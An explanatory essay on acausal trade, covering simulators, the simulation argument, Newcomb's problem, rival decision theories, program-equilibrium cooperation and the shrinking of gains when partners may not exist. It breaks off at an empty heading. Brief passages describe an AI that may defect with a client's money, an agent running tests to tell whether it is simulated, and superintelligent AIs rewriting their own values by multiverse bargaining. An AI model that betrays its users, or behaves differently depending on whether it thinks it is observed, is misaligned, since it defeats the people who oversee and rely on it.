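# Acausal trade with simulators and the pursuit of very unlikely gains

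## The decision and the ideas it rests on

Acausal trade is an exchange in which two parties, with no contact between them, each do what the other wants because they predict that the other will do the same. The parties are separated by a causal boundary, across which an agent can send no influence. For example, two civilisations may lie outside each other's light cones, so far apart that no signal from either can ever reach the other. The edge of a simulation is also a causal boundary, at least when nothing inside can affect the machine outside.

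One possible partner in such a trade is a simulator, a being that runs or predicts the agent and may act on the result. An agent that never sees any sign of a simulator might still suspect, on general grounds, that one exists and would reward certain behavior. Whether the agent should then behave that way is a problem for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals.

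### The planet offer

Take an agent that controls many planets and cares only about how many real ones it ends up with. It can give up one planet now. If it lives in base reality, a world that nobody is simulating, that planet is gone and nothing comes back. If a rewarding simulator is running it, the planet was never more than data in the simulator's machine, so giving it up costs nothing, and the simulator hands over V real planets. Call the probability of a rewarding simulator s. (The example comes from Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, where the agent is an AI, the planet is Earth and V is 10.)

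The usual way to weigh such an offer is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results. Accepting brings an expected gain of s × V planets and an expected loss of (1 − s) × 1. So it has the higher expected value when

s × V > (1 − s) × 1, which is the same as s > 1/(V + 1).

This slightly overstates the expected loss. Some simulators might run the agent and give nothing in return, and the planet isn't real in their simulations either. If the agent has probability u of being in such a simulation, the expected loss is 1 − s − u. The simpler figure, 1 − s, is close enough unless u is large.

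With V = 10, the break-even value of s is 1/11, about 9%. An agent that puts s at 5% expects to gain half a planet and lose 0.95 of one, so it should refuse. At 20%, it expects to gain two planets and lose 0.8 of one. Anyone who wants the agent to accept has to give it good reason to think that rewarding simulators are fairly likely.

Now let V be 10^12, a trillion planets. The break-even s drops to about 10^-12, roughly the chance that forty tosses of a fair coin all land heads. Hardly anyone can say whether a strange hypothesis is more or less likely than that. Evidence is little help, because s here is almost entirely a prior probability, the probability an agent assigns before looking at any evidence bearing on the case. Whoever makes the offer can also always promise more. For large V the condition is roughly s × V > 1, so a promise that is a thousand times less believable but a thousand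 times bigger meets it equally well. The size of the promise can now make up for the credibility that the offer needed when V was 10. Pascal's mugging, a case due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, has the same structure: accepting a stranger's absurd promise has the higher expected value because the promised amount is so large.

Whether the agent should accept turns on three questions:

1. Can its choice matter to the simulator at all? The inequality takes for granted that the reward hinges on what the agent does. A simulator that watches and then pays is easy enough to follow. One that pays on the strength of a prediction, made elsewhere or long ago, is harder. What counts is dependence, the degree to which the other party's action would differ if the agent's choice differed.
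2. Should an agent ever ignore a tiny s, however large V is?
3. What should an agent do if it cannot compute s well? When V is 10^12, an estimate that is off by a factor of a thousand can reverse the answer.

### The simulation argument

The best-known reason for thinking that s is not negligible comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live in a computer simulation. Bostrom's argument has a weaker conclusion, and it starts from a count of observers. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations at the human level that survive to a "posthuman" stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics allows. Let f_I be the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, detailed simulations of people like their forebears, and N_I the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The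 fraction of all observers with human-type experiences who live in simulations is then

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1).

The argument depends on N_I being huge. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10^42 a second. Such a computer could run the simulation using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. As an invented example, suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, one in a hundred of those is interested in running such simulations, and each of these runs a million. The product of the three numbers is 100, so f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. When N_I is huge, f_sim can be low only if f_P or f_I is very close to zero. So at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation becomes posthuman, almost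 none that does runs such simulations, or almost all observers like us live in simulations.

If x% of observers with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing you know indicates whether you are one of them, then your credence that you are simulated should be x%. Bostrom compares this to a stretch of junk DNA that x% of people carry with no outward effect. Someone who has never had a DNA test should put the chance of carrying it at x%, however much the carriers differ from one another in other ways.

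This doesn't show that we live in a simulation, as *The Simulation Argument*, a plainer presentation of the same reasoning, states explicitly. Bostrom suggests spreading one's credence about evenly over the three possibilities, which would put the chance of being simulated near one third. That is well above 1/11, but s also requires that the simulator reward the sacrifice. If an agent has a one-in-three chance of being simulated and V is 10, then at least a fifth of the simulators (weighted by how likely each is to be the one running it) must reward the sacrifice for the agent to break even by accepting, even assuming it loses nothing by giving up the planet in every simulated case. The argument also concerns observers with human-type experiences. An agent with planets to give away is not obviously one of them, so somebody would have to want simulations of that agent in particular.

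Bostrom writes that if nobody can be sure of living at the bottom level, everybody has to consider that simulators may reward or punish their actions, perhaps by moral criteria. But he thinks this has little practical effect, because ordinary empirical study of the world is still the best guide to how our simulators set it up.

### Newcomb's problem

If the simulators exist, the next question is whether a choice could matter to them across a causal boundary. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years over a smaller version of this question, called Newcomb's problem. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in box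 B if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| You take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice you make. Those who take only box B get, on average, p × $1,000,000. Those who take both get p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000, which simplifies to $1,001,000 − p × $1,000,000. The first amount is larger when p × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or when p is above 0.5005, so the predictor needs to be only slightly better than a coin flip for one-boxing to have the higher average. At 99% accuracy, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers average $11,000.

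The cutoff is this low because the prize in box B is so much larger than the sure amount. For a prize M and a sure amount k, the predictor must beat chance by k/(2M). If the prize is a thousand times larger, the required edge is a thousand times smaller. Similarly, a larger V in the planet offer allows a smaller s.

The case for taking both boxes doesn't depend on p. The predictor has left, and the money is either in box B or not. In either column of the table, taking both pays $1,000 more. Gardner's 1974 magazine column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from readers. Eighty-nine readers would take only box B and 37 would take both; the rest recommended cheating or rejected the set-up. Many of the one-boxers had worked out the .5005 cutoff and saw no puzzle. Nozick pointed out that this figure assumes each extra dollar is worth as much as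 the last. Some one-boxers treated the case for both boxes as an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this too simple, since a consistent two-boxer expects to get only $1,000 and still thinks that taking both is right.

### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory values an act by what it causes. Your choice now can't change what is in box B. If q is the probability you give to the million being there, taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, and taking only box B is worth q × $1,000,000. The theory therefore recommends taking both boxes, whatever q is.

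Evidential decision theory values an act by what you should expect given that you perform it. If you take one box, you should expect the million to be there. With a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so the theory recommends taking one box.

Nozick gave an example against choosing by evidence, which Gardner's column repeats. A man knows that either S or T is his father. S carried a gene that kills people in their thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The man would somewhat rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that S is his father and that he will die young, so he picks baseball. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", and he seems right, because the man's career doesn't change who his father was. Plain evidential decision theory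 seems to endorse the reasoning. More elaborate versions of the theory avoid the mistake, but they also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

A policy specifies what an agent does for each thing it might observe. Updateless decision theory recommends the policy that looked best before the agent observed anything. Before the predictor makes its forecast, a policy of taking one box looks better, so the theory recommends it. In Nozick's career case, no policy changes the man's parentage, so he can go to graduate school. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends a close relative of the theory, in which a decision is the output of a fixed mathematical function and an accurate predictor contains a model that computes the same function. Similarly, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe don't influence each other, but if both correctly compute 6288 + 1048,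 both show 7336. A gene doesn't compute the man's choice, so its correlation with that choice gives him no reason to change careers.

Updateless and evidential decision theory give different answers in counterfactual mugging, a worked example in Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. Paying now would lose you $100 and gain you nothing, so agents who follow causal or evidential decision theory refuse. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the idea, causal and evidential agents would see the value of agreeing to pay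 if asked before the toss.

The planet offer can take this form too. Suppose the agent finds proof that no simulator exists. A causal or evidential agent then sets s to zero and has no reason to accept the offer. An updateless agent may still give up the planet if the reward in the simulated case was for agents that would do so even after seeing such a proof.

Dai's formulation of the theory suits simulators particularly well. He treats a world as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure at some point as it runs. Base reality is one such program and the simulator's world is another, and both call the same procedure with the same input, because the agent can't tell them apart. The agent's choice of output therefore determines what happens in both. Weighting the two worlds by 1 − s and s and adding up the results gives the same inequality for the planet offer as before. Dai acknowledged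 that the theory doesn't explain how the agent forms beliefs about what logically follows from its procedure giving one output rather than another. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies these beliefs.

Defenders of causal decision theory reply that getting rich is not the same as being rational. The critique *On Functional Decision Theory* argues this using a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both then guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, so the critique holds that taking both is rational, even though most people who do so leave with $1,000 and most who take one box leave with a million. On this view, the predictor just happens to reward irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor rewards a predicted act, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one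 box.

That seems a fair answer to the charge that the game is rigged, though it won't persuade someone who thinks that only the effects of a choice matter. The two camps also disagree less than it appears. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself to taking one box before the prediction would do so, because binding herself would then cause the million to be there. They still disagree about how to choose when the prediction has already been made and there was no chance to commit beforehand.

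### Where the idea of acausal trade comes from

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter set out most of the central idea in a June 1983 magazine column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He had asked twenty friends by letter to each play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against the other nineteen, without consulting anyone. Each would get $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected, but a defector always earned more than a cooperator in the same group. Hofstadter argued that if reason alone dictates an answer, all the players must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, without influencing each other. He concluded that each player should cooperate, because everyone will make the same choice and they all do better if that choice is to cooperate. He called players who reason this way superrational.

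Most of his friends didn't see it. Five of the first seven replies he reports were defections, including one from Martin Gardner, who was reminded of Newcomb's paradox. One of the two cooperators had decided by tossing a coin. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep over his answer but couldn't find a way around the causal argument that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's.

The same column has a puzzle in which twenty people may each claim a billion dollars, and nobody gets anything unless exactly one person claims. Players who reason identically can't win by all making the same choice. LessWrong's entry on acausal trade gives the superrational answer, which is for each player to claim with probability 1/20. Even then, the chance that exactly one person claims is only about 38%.

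That entry traces the idea from Hofstadter to the philosopher Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* appeared in 2006. Drescher's agents are identical or similar, so each can infer from its own conduct what the other will do. Acausal trade does not require this similarity. The parties may want quite different things, and neither has to know that the other exists, so each must estimate the probability that a suitable partner exists. In the entry's toy example, one agent values time and the other values space, and either may find itself in a world rich in what only the other can use. Each does better overall by serving the other's goal in such a world, provided the other would do the same.

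Much of the later development happened on mailing lists and forums. Matolcsi traces the idea of bargaining through simulations to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging to March 2009 and Dai's post to August 2009. The term "acausal trade" was in use by 12 March 2012, the date EA Forum's *Acausal trade* gives for a LessWrong wiki article of that title by Joshua Fox and others. Academic philosophers had similar ideas, some of them earlier. Yudkowsky and Soares list David Gauthier, in 1994, as a forerunner of their own theory, along with Drescher and Dai.

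## How a choice could matter to someone it cannot reach

The planet offer makes sense only if the reward depends on what the agent does. This could happen in two ways, which require very different things of the agent's decision theory.

The first is the simulation route, in which the agent doesn't know whether it is the original or a copy running on the simulator's machine. If it is a copy, the simulator watches what it does and rewards it accordingly, so the act causes the reward in the ordinary way. This holds even though a causal boundary may separate the simulator from the original.

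On the prediction route, the agent is sure that it is the original, and nothing it does can reach the other party. The trade can work only if an accurate predictor on the far side of the boundary has worked out what the agent would do and acts on the answer.

### The simulation route

On the simulation route, an agent that follows causal decision theory can accept the planet offer if s × V > 1 − s, the same condition as for an evidential or updateless agent. It may even take only one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor runs a copy of it to forecast its choice, since it might be that copy.

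Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer make the same distinction in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024). Agents who cooperate because somebody may be simulating them are responding to the chance that the other party might observe their choice, and no school of decision theory disputes that reason. Hofstadter's superrational cooperation, by contrast, generally requires accepting the one-boxers' view of Newcomb's problem.

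The simulation route, though, requires the agent to care about what happens outside the simulation, because that is where the planets are. The philosopher Adam Elga described a case in which Dr. Evil faces a threat of torture if he turns out to be a simulated copy. The threat works on someone who cares about his own experiences but, as Kovařík and colleagues point out, not on an agent that cares only about the real world, even if that agent is itself a copy. To influence such an agent, the simulator has to offer something in the real world.

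The agent must also be unable to tell whether it is real or simulated. This is possible in principle for a computer program, because all its information about its surroundings arrives as a stream of bits, and someone could feed it the same stream in both cases. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity only if the other gives too. They each submit a small program to a trusted third party, who runs the programs against each other in simulation before the real run. Each program receives only a list of numbers, so it cannot tell which run is real. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need a convincing replica of each bank's website. An agent that controls many planets observes far more of the world, and it could choose experiments at random to test whether its world is fake.

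### The prediction route

An agent that is sure it is the original gets a different answer from each theory.

| | The agent may be a simulated copy | The agent is sure it is the original |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | Accept if s × V > 1 − s | Refuse |
| Evidential decision theory | Accept on the same condition | Accept if its choice is strong enough evidence of what the other party does |
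| Updateless and functional decision theory | Accept on the same condition | Accept if the other party's action depends strongly enough on its policy |

A causal decision theorist has a reason to bind herself before facing Newcomb's problem, since doing so would affect the prediction, but she loses that reason when the predictor is across a causal boundary. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) illustrates this with an imaginary "brand" that compels whoever bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. An agent reasoning causally has no reason to take the brand to benefit distant bearers, because it can't affect them. But a common ancestor of all these agents would want them all to have it, since the ancestor's choice does affect them. The paper adds that cooperating with a causal decision theorist across such a boundary would be foolish, since she wouldn't cooperate in return.

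Now take two civilisations, A and B, outside each other's light cones. A wants there to be as many forests as possible, anywhere in the universe. B wants monuments. Each has land that is poor for its own purpose and good for the other's. A trade between them would go like this:

1. A infers, from what it knows about how civilisations arise, that something like B probably exists. B infers the same about A.
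2. Each works out what the other wants and what the other could provide.
3. Each predicts the other's policy. A has to know whether B would plant forests if A built monuments, and also whether B would plant them if A didn't.
4. A builds monuments only if the difference between those two cases is large enough. B reasons likewise about forests.

To put numbers on the last step, let c be what it costs A to help and b what B's help is worth to A. Let p₁ be the probability that B helps if A does, and p₀ the probability that B helps if A doesn't. Then A should help if

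(p₁ − p₀) × b > c.

The difference p₁ − p₀ measures how much B's action depends on A's. The theories can share this formula but interpret the probabilities differently. For a causal decision theorist, A's act has no effect on B, so p₁ equals p₀ and the difference is always zero. For an evidential decision theorist, they are the probabilities A should assign to B helping after learning that A has helped or has not. In functional decision theory, they describe how likely B would be to help if A's decision procedure chose to help or chose not to.

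Suppose A loses 1 by helping and gains 3 if its partner helps. A then expects to gain from helping only if the dependence, meaning how much more likely the partner is to help if A helps than if A doesn't, is above one third. A very generous partner might help 90% of the time if A helps and 80% of the time if A doesn't, but the dependence is only 0.1, so A expects to lose 0.7 by helping. With a much less generous partner that helps half the time if A helps and never otherwise, the dependence is 0.5, and A expects to gain 0.5 by helping.

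The extreme case of a generous partner is a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. Suppose an agent plays a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against this rock. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Even an agent that follows functional decision theory defects for 3 points, because such agents cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, and the rock will cooperate whatever they do. A being that would help the agent regardless therefore gets nothing in return.

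An exception is a population in which a fraction r of the players are cooperate-rocks and the rest cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent that cooperates with everybody gets 2 points from each player. One that exploits rocks gets 3 from each rock and 1 from everybody else, for an average of 1 + 2r. Cooperating with rocks therefore gives a higher average score if they make up less than half of the population, but only because the other players' cooperation depends on it.

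B can easily be a cooperate-rock without meaning to be. Suppose B can't examine A closely, and decides to help any civilisation that seems to have an even chance of repaying. Then B helps A whether or not A would repay, and A does better by keeping its land. Even if B is good at telling honest civilisations from dishonest ones on the whole, A has reason to repay only if B would have treated it differently had its policy been different. If A can make itself look trustworthy without being so, B would have helped it either way.

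### Running the other party

In a 2018 blog post, Scott Alexander imagined AIs predicting strangers that well by brute-force simulation. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) retells his story, in which every consistent mathematical structure is a universe and many universes come under the control of an AI powerful enough to simulate all the others. Each AI negotiates with the AIs it simulates and expects the same negotiations, with the same result, to be happening in other universes. A huge number of separate deals would be clumsy, so each AI rewrites itself to pursue a compromise between everybody's values. The stronger AIs give the weaker ones a fair share because they might have been the weak ones, which is also why an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging. To influence beings that haven't joined the pact, its members take the simulation route and run many copies of those beings.

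Game theorists have studied what simulation can and can't achieve in much smaller versions of this situation. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), one player can pay to find out what the other will do. Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting an AI from the company Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If it defects, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. When Alice can't simulate the AI, the equilibrium (where neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone) is that Bobble is very likely to defect and Alice walks away, so nobody makes any money.

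Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI first. There is then a new equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates five times out of six, trusting blindly the rest of the time. If she trusts blindly, she expects 0.93 × $25,000 − 0.07 × $100,000 = $16,250. If she simulates, she avoids the loss but pays the fee, and again expects $16,250. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, since it gets $150,000 the one time in six that Alice doesn't simulate. Both are better off than when Alice walks away. If simulation gets cheaper, Bobble defects less often, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. At a cost of $1,000, Bobble would defect 1% of the time.

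This generalises to games in which distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. Specifically, Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could openly commit to an action first. They prove that simulation always creates an equilibrium that is better for both if the simulator gives up little enough payoff to simulate, except in games where the way the simulator breaks ties matters to the other player.

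In other games, simulation does harm. Suppose two people could start a business worth 100 to each of them, and one would keep her profit in an account behind a four-letter password. Her partner wouldn't risk jail by guessing one password out of 456,976, but if he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and rob her. She foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither gets the 100. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never help the player being simulated.

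Being able to simulate the other player can even hurt the simulator. In one of the paper's examples, the simulator gets 2 in the original game and the other player gets 1. When simulation is free, there is also an equilibrium in which the other player picks a different action, knowing that the simulator will see it and adapt. The other player effectively moves first and gets 2, while the simulator gets 1. A party to an acausal trade could face the same problem, since a partner that knows it will be predicted can commit to demanding better terms for itself.

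All of these results assume that one player has access to the other's program and that the simulation is perfect, including the outcome of any random choice. They also assume that the simulated player can't react to being simulated, and that the program Alice tests is the one that later handles her money. Alice has access because Bobble chose to share some of its code.

If both parties try to simulate each other, A's simulation of B contains B's simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on without end. In earlier work, Oesterheld avoids this with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's choice. If that probability is 1%, the chain stops after about a hundred levels on average.

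Kovařík and colleagues' 2024 paper instead uses a shared device that runs both players' programs against each other and shows the players the result before they act. One simulation isn't enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because players who have just watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody is watching them, so they defect. The device therefore has to be recursive, so that the simulated players also watch a simulation, and so on. At each level there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device runs no simulation and the players must act at once. A player can count the simulations below it but can't tell whether there are any above.

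The main theorem is that this is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with probability p (here 99%) of another round after each one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Suppose both players cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect. A player about to act should put the chance that it is real at 1%. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, a real player gains 1 point by defecting. If a simulated player defects, the players above see it, and the real players end up with 1 point each instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore stable, and by the same calculation it is stable whenever p is at least one half.

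Repeated games have many equilibria, and this game has them too. If p is high enough, any possible outcome is an equilibrium, even a very lopsided one, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. For example, one player could insist on being allowed to defect against a cooperator whenever the number of simulations below is divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The paper predicts that the device will do good in practice, because people would hand their decisions to it only if they all expected to gain. That reason doesn't apply to acausal trade, where somebody may simulate an agent without asking. Two parties on opposite sides of a causal boundary also can't share a device that holds both of their programs.

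### Proving what the other party will do

An agent can also predict a program by reasoning about its code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code. Moshe Tennenholtz had earlier considered a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Two such programs cooperate, but adding a comment to the code of one makes both defect.

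Critch's FairBot is more flexible. It looks for a proof, up to k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. For large enough k, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though it looks as if each will wait for the other to make the first move, run out of time and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and none of them got it right at first.

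The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can prove p itself. The argument below ignores the limit on length at first.

1. Let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of p. So if p is provable, p is true, and one can prove this just by reading the code.
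3. By Löb's theorem, p is provable.
4. Each copy finds a proof and cooperates.

The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch's version adds a limit. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". Suppose the system can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For systems whose proofs are easy to check, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k.

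The result also holds for programs that aren't identical. An agent is fair if a proof that its opponent will cooperate is enough to make it cooperate, and if it searches for longer proofs when its opponent's program is longer. Critch proves that any two fair agents cooperate if their limits on proof length are high enough. A defector can't exploit FairBot, because FairBot won't find a proof that the defector will cooperate, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. But FairBot isn't ideal, because it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 2 points when it could have scored 3 by defecting.

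Proving what a program will do can take much less computation than simulating it. A simulator has to repeat all of its target's steps, including any simulation the target runs. A proof can use only the few lines of code that determine the answer, and it can refer to the other party's reasoning without writing it all out. This is how the two FairBots avoid an infinite regress. Proofs save computation only if there is a good way to find them, because trying every text up to k characters takes time that grows exponentially with k.

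The theorem assumes that each agent has the other's complete source code. That is easy to arrange for two programs on the same server, but across a causal boundary, A would have to deduce B's program from general principles and could never check the result.

### Objections

If an agent plans to defect after the other party has made its prediction, that plan is part of what the other party predicts. Critch considers two FairBots on separate computers that print their answers at the same time. Although neither printout affects the other, a FairBot could not do better by printing "defect", because a program that did so would be a different program. Its opponent would have read its code, found no proof that it would cooperate, and defected too. No program can get the 3 points for defecting against a cooperating FairBot unless the proof system is unsound.

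A causal decision theorist can still reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that the other side's answer is already fixed. A more practical worry is that a predictor may be good but imperfect. If the agent can hide its last step, it can cheat, and a partner who realises this won't trade.

Heinen argues that acausal trade of the kind Alexander describes is impossible, whether or not the simulations are perfect. A perfect simulation of a universe is indistinguishable from a real universe, so it is a real universe. Real universes cannot communicate with each other, but a trader has to observe its simulations, which would be communication. So nobody can trade by means of perfect simulations.

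This argument seems to fail. Alexander rules out signals between causally separate universes, but even a perfect simulation runs on a computer inside the trader's own universe, and reading its output sends nothing to the distant original. Heinen also says that seeing the simulation would change the host and divert it from its original course. This complicates matters because the other side must then predict a host that has seen the simulation, but FairBot and the recursive device deal with the same circularity.

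His case against imperfect simulations is better. Small errors grow over time, so a simulated universe drifts away from the real one, and nobody can detect the drift without seeing the original. A simple mind also can't keep up with a more complex one. The traders would need to agree on a limit to their complexity, which they couldn't do without already being able to trade.

To trade with B, A only has to work out whether B's help depends on A's. It doesn't have to follow B's universe moment by moment, which drift would make impossible, and it can be wrong quite often if the possible gain is large compared with what it gives up. Complexity is the harder problem. A weak party may be able to prove something simple about a strong one if the strong one has arranged its program to make that easy. If it can't, its action doesn't depend on what the strong party would do, and it is in the same position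 as the rock. Heinen's argument therefore suggests that very unequal parties will find acausal trade hard, but it doesn't show that acausal trade is impossible.

An agent can value goods beyond a causal boundary even though it will never see them. Many people care about strangers in countries they will never visit, and wish that people long dead had suffered less. But if A cares only about forests it can visit, then b is zero on the prediction route and A has no reason to trade under any decision theory. An agent may also discount distant goods. If A values a distant forest at a tenth of a nearby one, b shrinks to a tenth and the dependence has to be ten times greater to compensate. The agent in the planet offer counts real planets wherever they are, so planets it will never see still matter to it.

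### Trade and evidential cooperation

In a trade, each party helps because the other has predicted what it will do and would act differently if the prediction were different. Evidential cooperation does not require either party to predict the other. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) introduces it with a prisoner's dilemma between two artificial agents. Because they run the same code, one agent's cooperation is excellent evidence that the other cooperates too.

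Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applied this to the universe at large. A big enough universe probably contains many civilisations that we can never reach, and some of them make decisions in much the same way as we do. If we take their values into account, it becomes more likely that they do the same for ours. Oesterheld argues that, to get the most out of this, all participants should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's goals. He thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what those goals are.

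The formula for A and B still applies, but the dependence now comes from likeness instead of prediction, so the agent you help doesn't have to be the one that helps you. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. No two of them have anything to trade. But if all three reason alike, A's decision to help B is evidence that C will decide to help A. If A gives up 1 unit by helping B and gains 3 units when C helps, A should help B when doing so raises the probability of C's help by more than a third.

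Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating in such cases. According to Treutlein, functional decision theory and some variants of causal decision theory do too, but standard causal decision theory does not. However, it is hard to know how alike two strangers are. In *Anthropic decision theory*, agents branded X need not cooperate with agents branded Y, even if the brands are otherwise the same. An evidential cooperator relies on a correlation with minds it has never studied, whereas a trader has at least examined its partner's policy.

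An agent could give up its planet on these grounds even if no simulators existed. It would have to think that similar agents elsewhere face a similar choice about something it values, and that its own sacrifice makes theirs likely enough to justify losing the planet.

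## How the gains shrink when the partner may not exist

Before trading forests for monuments, A had to infer that something like B probably exists. If A thinks this is unlikely, it should expect less from the trade and offer less. B can't be sure that A exists either, and if B also offers less for that reason, A has even less to gain.

Stuart Armstrong worked out the size of this effect in *Acausal trade*, a 2017 series of posts. He imagines a finite number N of separate rooms, each of which may contain an agent. Each agent acts only in its own room and has its own utility function, a numerical measure of how well things go by its values. It can give up some of its own utility to raise another agent's. The agents never meet, aren't sure which of the others exist or what they want, and may not know N. Armstrong counts a deal as fair if both sides get the same benefit, each measured in its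 own units.

### The double decrease

Suppose you are in one of two rooms and another agent may be in the other. The more you help it, the more each further unit of help lowers your own utility. Once you have raised its utility by x, raising it further lowers yours by x per unit, so giving h units lowers yours by h²/2 in total. The other agent is in the same position. You both follow functional decision theory, so each of you expects the other, if it exists, to make the same choice.

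If both sides certainly exist, every unit of help brings one unit in return. Each side keeps helping until a further unit would mean giving up 1. It gives up 1/2 to provide 1 unit of help and receives 1 unit, for a net gain of 1/2.

Now suppose that each agent knows it exists but gives the other only a probability q of existing.

1. A unit of help now brings only q units in return on average, because there may be nobody to match it.
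2. Each side stops helping when the marginal cost reaches q. It gives q units and pays q²/2.
3. The other agent exists with probability q and, if it does, gives q units. The expected return is q × q = q².
4. The expected gain is q² − q²/2 = q²/2.

| Probability q that the partner exists | Help given | Cost | Expected return | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
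| 10^-6 | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-13 | 10^-12 | 5 × 10^-13 |

Armstrong calls this the double decrease. A partner that is ten times less likely to exist is worth a hundred times less, because it also gives ten times less if it does exist. Cutting back is still the right response, because at q = 0.1 an agent that kept giving a full unit would lose 0.5 for an expected return of at most 0.1.

In the planet offer, V stays the same however small s is. That makes more sense for a stranger's promise than for a trade. A simulator might offer planets in the hope that a real agent will give up a real planet. The less likely it thinks such an agent is to exist, the less it should offer, so V would tend to fall with s.

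### Many possible partners

A large universe could make up for some of this. Suppose there are n possible partners, each of which exists with probability q, independently of the others. Suppose also that helping one doesn't make it harder to help another, and that the gains add up. The total expected gain is then nq²/2, which equals the gain from one certain partner when n = 1/q². Armstrong doesn't work out this case, but it follows from his formula by simple arithmetic. For q = 10^-6, it takes 10^12 candidates, about a million of which would actually exist. If the gain fell only in proportion to q, a million candidates would be enough.

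If the candidates exist independently of one another, the expected gain is the same but much safer. With 10^12 independent candidates, the agent gives up 0.5 units in total and almost certainly gets back about 1, a millionth of a unit from each of about a million partners. If the candidates instead all exist or all fail to exist, the agent still gives up 0.5 units but almost certainly gets nothing, with a one in a million chance of getting a million units.

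Armstrong finds that when all the partners certainly exist, the gain grows in proportion to their number, or faster if one action can serve several of them at once. When one action does serve several partners, losing one also makes helping the others less worthwhile, so the double decrease appears even though the remaining partners certainly exist.

### What the result depends on

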